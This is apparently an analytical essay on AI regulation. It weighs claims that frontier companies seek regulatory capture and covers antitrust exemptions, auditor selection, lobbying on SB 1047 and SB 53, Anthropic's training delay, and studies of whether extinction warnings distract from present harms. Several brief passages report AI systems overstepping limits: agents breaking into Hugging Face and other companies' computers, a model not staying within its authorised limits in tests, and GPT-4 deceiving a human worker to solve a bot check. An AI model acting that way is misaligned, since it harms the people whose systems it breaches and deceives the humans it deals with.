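The antitrust exemption's progress through Congress has been hard to follow. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* (Asianet Newsable) cites a Bloomberg report that the bill included the Banks-Schiff text. In late November, lawmakers still hoped to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

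### The cartel objection

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics see this request as a plan by the largest companies to stop competing. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also worry that the exemption would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The same article describes Amodei's own proposal as narrow.

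The objection has a sound economic basis. Each leading company spends billions of dollars a year to keep up with the others. If they all agreed to slow down, they would save much of that money and go on selling their existing models, while customers waited longer for better ones. The companies would profit from the agreement even if AI posed no danger, so a company's willingness to join is weak evidence that it believes AI is dangerous.

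Defenders of coordination describe the race between AI companies as a collective action problem, in which the companies would all be better off if they cooperated but each has a reason not to. Members of a price-fixing cartel are in the same position. However, the public gets lower prices when a cartel member stops cooperating, whereas it bears more risk when a company does so in a dangerous race. A court can't tell the two situations apart by looking at how the companies behave. It has to assess how dangerous the technology is, which judges in antitrust cases usually try to avoid.

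Some facts count against the cartel reading. Anthropic wants outsiders to verify any pause, whereas cartels normally hide from outsiders. The companies also disagree about whether they need a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI didn't need one for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But those talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not slowing down, so his remark doesn't establish whether a slowdown would be legal.

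For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of unnamed antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to coordinate on safety. The most common answer was that companies need guidance but not an exemption from antitrust law. Several experts suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber did not report how many experts gave each answer, so the responses are a better guide to the arguments than to the balance of opinion.

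### Remedies

The White House Accord of September 2026 lets companies pick and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls this danger "evaluator shopping" and suggests that a government agency rate evaluators and assign the good ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly split 473 factories that had to undergo pollution audits into two groups. Half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The others were randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid those auditors a flat fee, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they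 audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. A smoke reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. And few organisations can evaluate frontier models, so there are few to choose from at random.

An agency can favour a company more easily if nobody sees its reasons. If it has to publish them each time it blocks or approves a model, rivals can compare their treatment and go to court. Anthropic's framework offers legislators several possible safeguards, such as making the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards or letting it act only on a fixed list of violations. With such a list, however, the agency couldn't act on a danger that the legislators hadn't foreseen.

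A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. This helps remove rules that have outlived their purpose, because companies that benefit from them have to defend them again in public. The draft federal override of state AI laws would have expired after three years unless Congress extended it. If Stigler's theory is right, this remedy is weak on its own, because established companies will still be the best organised when the vote comes. Expiry could also remove a useful safeguard just as models became more dangerous. Anthropic prefers that an agency review numerical cut-offs every year, which would at least keep them current.

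Legislators could also rely on liability instead of licensing. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but they would pay for the harm it caused. This would remove the wait that hurts start-ups and leave no licensing agency to capture. R Street would go further and let competing private bodies, modeled on insurers and credit-rating agencies, set most of the rules. Rating agencies are a poor example, because banks chose and paid the agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

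Agenda-setting needs slower remedies because it happens before anyone has written a rule. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government, independent funding for researchers and evaluators, stricter ethics rules for officials who move into industry, and earlier access to drafts for civil society groups. Most of the experts they interviewed doubted that transparency about lobbying would be enough. Many thought little could be done about officials who simply admire the people they regulate.

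Steven Shavell, a law professor and economist at Harvard, showed in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability gives companies too little reason to be careful when they couldn't pay for all the harm they might do. This is a serious flaw for the worst risks, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any AI company owns. A start-up with few assets would have the least to lose. Legislators could make developers buy insurance, but the premium would be another fixed cost for small firms.

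## Do the leading AI companies act as the capture argument predicts?

When legislators have drafted binding rules for AI, most of the leading companies have opposed or tried to weaken them. Companies that wanted regulation to protect them from competitors would have behaved differently. Anthropic has supported more of these rules than the other companies have, and critics now accuse mainly Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

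### The accusation

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists used this fear to argue for laws that would damage open-source developers. Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, which was hard to reconcile with a plot by big technology companies.

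In October 2025, David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, wrote in a post that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies.

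In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a testing body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the proposed body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences, and predicted that it would "become pure regulatory capture". Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that he feared voluntary standards would become compulsory and shut out open models.

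Demis Hassabis had proposed such a body in July. 莊 reported in *DeepMind CEO示警* that under his plan, companies would submit a frontier model up to 30 days before release, and the review would later become mandatory for models from every country. Sacks had compared the scheme to drug and aircraft approvals that take years. Thirty days is far shorter, though an understaffed agency could easily miss that deadline.

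Amodei's essays of 2026 drew similar attacks. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology adviser, listed three barriers to competition: limits on open models, compliance rules too complex for a ten-person start-up, and export controls on chips. The last example doesn't support his case, because he thinks the controls pushed China into building a stronger chip industry, which would have given American companies more competition.

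*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 Townhall column, makes a better objection. Amodei's September essay asked for audits, which cost a large company relatively little, but didn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its sales grew. The column also objects that early investors in Anthropic, such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund many of the groups that call for regulation. That overlap is a good reason for governments to choose the evaluators themselves, but it is weaker evidence of a commercial plan, because both men were funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

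Hot Air complained that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, about a hundredth of what the leading models now take. But Anthropic's June framework exempts developers without large AI revenue or research spending, so the low threshold would cover small companies only if the sample legislation left that exemption out.

Amodei has answered the accusation several times. In October 2025 he said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models, but not for those that train competing ones. In August 2026 he said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller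 competitors, as Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

Kahn's own defence was that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, although it regulates them quite heavily and big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a frontier AI company, so a rule that drives out a few entrants harms competition much less among restaurants than among frontier AI companies.

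Max von Thun, who runs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a milder version of the accusation. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he accepted that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", but he thought the companies were vulnerable because they "don't have huge moats", meaning lasting advantages over competitors. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed American ones, and open-weight models are usually cheaper. Von Thun worries that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel", even if nobody is lying.

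### What would count as evidence?

At least three motives could explain a company's position on a safety rule, and they lead to different predictions.

| Behaviour | Wants protection from rivals | Wants to avoid costs | Fears the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to binding rules | Supports those that cost rivals more | Opposes them | Supports them |
| Exemptions for small firms | Opposes them | Doesn't care much | Accepts them while small firms pose little danger |
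| Rules that bind the company itself | Accepts them if rivals suffer more | Opposes them | Accepts them |
| Timing of its warnings | When rivals catch up | Seldom warns | When models become more dangerous |

A company seeking protection from competition could support one rule and oppose another, so support for "regulation" in general is weak evidence of any motive. It matters more whom a particular rule would have burdened.

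### Europe's AI Act and the fight over SB 1047

OpenAI lobbied for looser rules in Brussels before Sam Altman called for stricter ones in Washington. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents it had obtained from the European Commission under freedom-of-information rules. In one, from September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use a model for risky purposes, not on those that build it.

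Many of those customers are much smaller than their suppliers, so the lobbying would have moved costs onto small firms, as capture theory predicts. But it would have done so by weakening the rules for large developers rather than by creating requirements that only they could meet.

In May 2023, Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. He may have sincerely preferred an American licensing system to the EU's requirements, but he was resisting a law that was about to pass while supporting one that nobody had written yet.

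California's SB 1047 came closer to a direct test. It applied to very large models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, in a letter that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should handle the risks. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, responded that Altman had often called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

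In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to remove from his bill a planned new regulator and the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. It preferred to make developers liable if a poor safety plan led to a disaster. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Anthropic ended up favouring a rule that would bind it, but only after persuading Wiener to make the rule less strict. Its preference for liability also weakens the complaint that it wants audits to escape lawsuits.

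Elon Musk supported SB 1047 even though it could have covered his own company, xAI. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up programme Y Combinator fought it. Most large developers and many start-ups opposed the bill, whereas a law that protected large companies from small ones should have divided them. This was partly because start-ups feared that Meta would stop releasing open-weight models if it could be liable for what others did with them. Newsom's veto message also fits the capture argument poorly, because one of his objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models.

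### Positions on later laws

The companies' positions have varied a good deal since then.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Sought lighter duties on general-purpose models | Much less prominent in the lobbying | Google sought to move duties to users of models |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Google signed; Meta refused |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Opposed |
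| SB 53, 2025 | Accepted it after it passed | Supported it before it passed | No public support before it passed |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Welcomed the final version | Criticised an early version, then supported the law | No prominent support |
| SB 813, from 2025 | No prominent campaign | No prominent campaign | No prominent campaign |
| Federal override of state laws, 2025 | Asked for it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws; wanted a federal standard | Lobbied for it |

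The leading AI companies split most clearly over SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic already published much of what the law requires, so complying meant little extra work for it and may have meant more for some competitors. However, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wanted thresholds to protect start-ups, and he had criticised an early version of New York's RAISE Act partly because it might hurt smaller companies. A company seeking a barrier to entry would have had no reason to object to a bill on those grounds.

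If the capture argument is right, SB 813 should have attracted incumbents, which could easily afford its voluntary certification. But the nonprofit Fathom did most of the public advocacy for the bill. Companies can lobby privately, so their public silence is only slight evidence against the argument.

Most of the leading companies wanted Congress to override state laws. OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for federal rules that would displace them, and the *Financial Times* reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pressing for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei, however, called the ban "far too blunt" in the *New York Times*. A ban with no federal rules in its place would have cut costs for every developer, including start-ups, so this lobbying looks more like an effort to avoid costs than to exclude rivals.

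By the summer of 2026, Google and Anthropic were asking for binding oversight of frontier models. Google's June policy framework called for government-overseen audits, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, went further the same month and asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that he would be accused of wanting to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

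By then the companies had another reason to want formal rules. In June the White House told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. The government had also blocked Anthropic's Fable model earlier that month. A company facing delays at officials' discretion might prefer a written test with a deadline, whether or not it wanted to burden other companies.

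### Money on both sides of the midterms

Leading the Future, the funding group that wants light regulation, launched in August 2025 with over $100 million pledged. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta separately planned to spend about $65 million to help candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections.

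In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The gift equals nearly a third of what Public First spent on the midterms. Spending that much on stricter rules makes more commercial sense if Anthropic expects them to protect its market than if it expects to lose by them. The group also supports export controls on advanced chips, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic almost nothing.

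Members of the AI industry were paying to defeat each other's candidates, so a theory that treats the industry as having a single aim can't explain their behavior. Their business models explain part of the disagreement. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and Meta has published many of its models, so both have more to lose from limits on open models than Anthropic, which keeps its models closed and presents itself to customers as the cautious supplier.

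Business models don't explain Brockman's behaviour so easily. He funded the campaign for light regulation in 2025, but joined Altman's call for limits on superintelligence in November 2026. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may have concluded that the new Congress would regulate anyway and that OpenAI should influence the rules.

### Did the warnings follow the competition?

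Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for pacing while cheap Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She thinks the companies have safety concerns as well as "commercial anxiety". In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

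But July was also when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The threat from competitors and the evidence of danger grew together, so the timing fits both explanations. OpenAI also signed that month's letter in favour of open-weight models, which fear of open competition alone would hardly explain.

The events of spring 2023 don't separate them either. Company heads signed the extinction statement in May, when OpenAI seemed far ahead of everyone, which suggests that they weren't responding to competition. But in a memo leaked earlier that month, a Google engineer had warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" against open-source developers. Musk's timing is more suspicious because he signed the pause letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI, when a pause would have helped his new company catch up.

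Capture theory predicts that a company will favor barriers to entry more once it is established, and Anthropic's history is the best evidence for that timing. In 2024, when its sales were well below OpenAI's, Anthropic argued against letting the state act before harm occurred. Its valuation grew from $183 billion in autumn 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and in June 2026 it asked for an agency that could block a model in advance.

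Amodei gave a different reason for the change. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he said his company's Mythos Preview model had shown that frontier AI posed real risks to infrastructure and national security, so disclosure was no longer enough. Outsiders can check part of this claim, because other companies' models also became much better at hacking. A slowdown would not clearly help Anthropic, since it could let rivals narrow the company's lead, as Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* noted.

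### Scott Alexander's defence

The most direct reply to the accusation came in October 2026 from the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought this debate, unlike many about AI, was not hard to resolve. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plot would be "incredibly dumb".

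For the views of outside experts, Alexander relied on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. It covered 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. A 2023 survey by Grace's group had found similar levels of worry.

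This is strong evidence against Ng's suggestion that technology companies manufactured the fear. AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, has received money from funds linked to Tallinn and Moskovitz, but donors didn't choose the researchers who answered. About 15% of those invited took part in the 2023 edition, and worried people may be more likely to reply.

The survey doesn't give separate figures for academics and company employees, so it doesn't show whether the two groups are equally worried. It also doesn't show that the academics want the rules Anthropic proposes. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still oppose a licensing agency, perhaps because they distrusted the companies that would advise it.

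Alexander also named people who risked or gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, risking about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Critics reply that Coxon had worked there for four months at most, and that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him the day after he spoke out. Wilcox (2026) thought the publicity operation deserved scrutiny. But professional publicity is compatible with a sincere warning, and it doesn't explain why Coxon would leave a well-paid job.

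The argument about company leaders is strongest for Amodei. In October 2013, when he wasn't working in technology, he discussed the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, according to a 62-page record of the conversation that Alexander found. In a 2017 interview, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped to get competing AI organisations to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that a coalition of AI companies might coordinate with an international body to avoid an arms race.

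Altman has a similar record. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and he soon called for governments to regulate it. Both men voiced this fear before their companies existed, so they cannot have invented it to protect those companies.

Still, a belief from 2013 doesn't show who would benefit from a law in 2027. In Bruce Yandle's story the campaigners and the profiteers are different people, but the head of an AI company could be both. If Amodei's preferred law drives out a competitor, the competitor loses just as much whether or not he sincerely fears superintelligence. His sincerity affects how far officials should trust his description of the danger, but they have to examine the law's effects separately. Lawfare recommended taking Amodei's views seriously while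 remembering his "significant skin in the game".

Alexander's claim that this would be a poor plot is plausible. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centres, which Anthropic needs. Alarm about AI has also led to the Sanders-Casar bill, which would bar Anthropic from building its most ambitious products. A company that only wanted to exclude start-ups could have quietly asked for an expensive certification scheme.

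But companies sometimes follow bad strategies, and a risky one can appeal to a company with a lot to gain. The Townhall columnist estimated that Anthropic had lost $10–15 billion between 2021 and 2025, and argued that a barrier built at public expense was the cheapest advantage it could get. So the weakness of the plan makes a deliberate plot less likely but doesn't rule it out. It doesn't affect von Thun's version, which doesn't depend on anyone having a plan.

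### Pauses, delays and the flotation

In September 2026 Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for Washington, arguing that their companies already set the pace. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt (Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduced the post).

OpenAI had already slowed down a little. Kahn reported that it paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and some of its largest runs for longer. Later in September, according to Reuters, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These delays are weak evidence of concern for the public because, as Sacks pointed out, a company whose product might break into other people's computers has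 its own liability and reputation to think about.

Anthropic's six-week delay is stronger evidence, since no incident forced it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory. The National quoted him as saying the delay didn't follow a safety or security incident. Anthropic had also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reported that the company postponed the internal use of one frontier model and planned to move 100 more employees to safety work.

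The training delay might cost Anthropic roughly $750 million in revenue. The company's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, or $7.5 billion for six weeks, and the estimate assumes, without evidence, that having the new model six weeks earlier would have raised revenue by a tenth during that time. Losing ground to competitors could matter more. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google didn't wait, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

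Anthropic also kept selling. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. It went public the same month at a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the flotation, too late to deter the first buyers. The shares rose between 5% and 8% the day he announced it, so investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a serious sacrifice, although the share price had been volatile since the flotation.

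In February 2026, Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over competitors. The November delay went beyond what that weaker policy required. But a company can cancel a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and the February change showed that Anthropic would revise a commitment under competitive pressure.

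Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period but wants the law to make everyone wait several times as long, which shows a similar limit to what it will do alone. A company would ask for this difference if it believed in the danger but feared losing to a rival, or if it was ahead and wanted to slow its rivals.

Campaigners for stricter limits doubt Anthropic for the opposite reason to the one Sacks gives. thezvi complained that Amodei's January essay affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing very much. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wanted regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

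One sceptic quoted by Hot Air claimed that Anthropic had missed its training schedule and presented the delay as restraint. He gave no evidence, but outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's account. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. If their access extends to training plans, they could report whether the next model was ready to train in November.

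## Does talk of catastrophe advertise AI or distract from present harms?

Critics make two other complaints about talk of extinction, and either could be right without the other. Unlike the accusation of regulatory capture, both would apply even if no government ever regulated AI. The first is that the warnings advertise AI by suggesting that it is powerful enough to end the world. The second is that they draw attention and money away from the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance, poor working conditions and the unpaid use of artists' work.

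### The reply to the pause letter

Both complaints appeared within days of the pause letter. Its organisers had cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", in which Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others argued that language models produce fluent text without understanding it. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors replied on 31 March 2023 through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded.

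They supported some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks on synthetic media. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do, encouraged people to trust them uncritically and shifted responsibility from the companies to the machines. They wanted governments to deal with the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also called for companies to disclose their training data and model designs. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the paper, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

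The reply also claimed that the letter addressed none of the present harms. That is an overstatement, because the letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs. Most of the signers interviewed later worried more about such problems than about an apocalypse.

### Do warnings sell AI?

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They dismissed as junk science a Microsoft paper that claimed to find signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, and complained that people who fear AI and people who sell it cite the same papers. KQED summarised their view as that AI's boosters and its doomers are flip sides of the same coin. Warnings that future models might overpower humanity can help sell current ones, because a customer who believes them is unlikely to doubt that today's model can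 handle a simple task such as answering emails.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that companies volunteer alarming stories in system cards, the documents that describe a model's training, tests and failures, because such stories are excellent free advertising. In the card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The card left out the prompts and help that people had supplied. OpenAI published that card voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now makes such reports compulsory for large developers.

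Cal Newport, a computer scientist, calls AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks them to behave like ordinary consumer businesses, which explain what a product is good for and promise not to cause a disaster with it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thinks the companies spread fear to manufacture public trust.

If the warnings are meant to build trust in AI, they aren't working. Two-thirds of voters in November's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the obvious response to hearing that AI will become vastly more powerful is to ask why the companies are racing to build it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Dario Amodei blamed the public's hostility more on decades of distrust of companies and governments than on AI leaders' warnings. He has an obvious interest in that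 answer, but even his critics in the industry complain that his warnings have put people off AI.

Warnings of catastrophe may still impress investors, even if they frighten the public. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues considered this possibility in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, as talk of extinction spread. But they found no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this isn't a neutral verdict.

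The critics haven't supplied the missing evidence either, since neither the DAIR reply nor Hanna and Bender's article gives figures on investors or customers. A researcher could test the claim by showing a warning about a model to randomly chosen business customers and comparing what they would pay for the model with what customers who hadn't seen the warning would pay. Without a test like this, there are only suggestive episodes, such as the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day Amodei announced the company's training delay, and one day's trading is very weak evidence.

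Warnings of catastrophe may still be good advertising for AI, but critics who call them hype can no longer assume that the warnings describe imaginary technology. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that give random answers to questions, and called rogue AI a fantasy. Models have since solved open mathematical problems and broken into other companies' computers.

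### The tobacco comparison

The distraction argument doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Its most pointed recent version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) begins with a meeting of American cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The executives decided to ask for more evidence on the harms of smoking rather than directly deny the existing evidence, and for decades they told regulators that "more research is needed."

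He argues that AI companies found a better method in directing attention to a future catastrophe, which makes today's discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who build these systems can control them. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen's speech of September 2023, in which she quoted the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary commitments AI companies had made in Washington. He doubts that executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed how powerful the story was and used it.

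The tobacco comparison also weakens his argument. Cigarette companies played down the danger because admitting it would have invited regulation, and he notes that the nuclear industry did the same. A company that says its product might kill everyone runs a much bigger risk of being regulated, as the Sanders-Casar bill shows. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point.

Some of his history is also questionable. He writes that American government documents from around 2016 never listed societal collapse among AI's risks, but the White House's main report on AI that year mentioned that superintelligent machines might leave humans extinct. The report concluded that such long-term concerns should have little influence on current policy, and he is right that the emphasis later changed. He also says von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act a few months after her speech. The Commission proposed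 its delays in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and justified them mainly by the burden on business and the lack of technical standards.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

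Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, all on a single topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone would not differ between the groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on these ratings. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

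| Rating | Study and scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
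| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about extinction became more worried about it, but their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first study it rose slightly. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

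In the second study (second-to-last row), people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms almost half a point lower, with a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. We would expect this fall if the distraction argument were right, since bias may look minor beside the end of humanity. The third study was larger and didn't find the same fall. Judging by its unadjusted p-value, the true effect there was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely.

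The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which frightened readers stop caring about anything else. But participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants could also give every problem the highest rating, while newspapers have limited space and a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI can't spend it on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

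### What newspapers covered

The largest relevant study suggests that extinction never dominated news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into several categories.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
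|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
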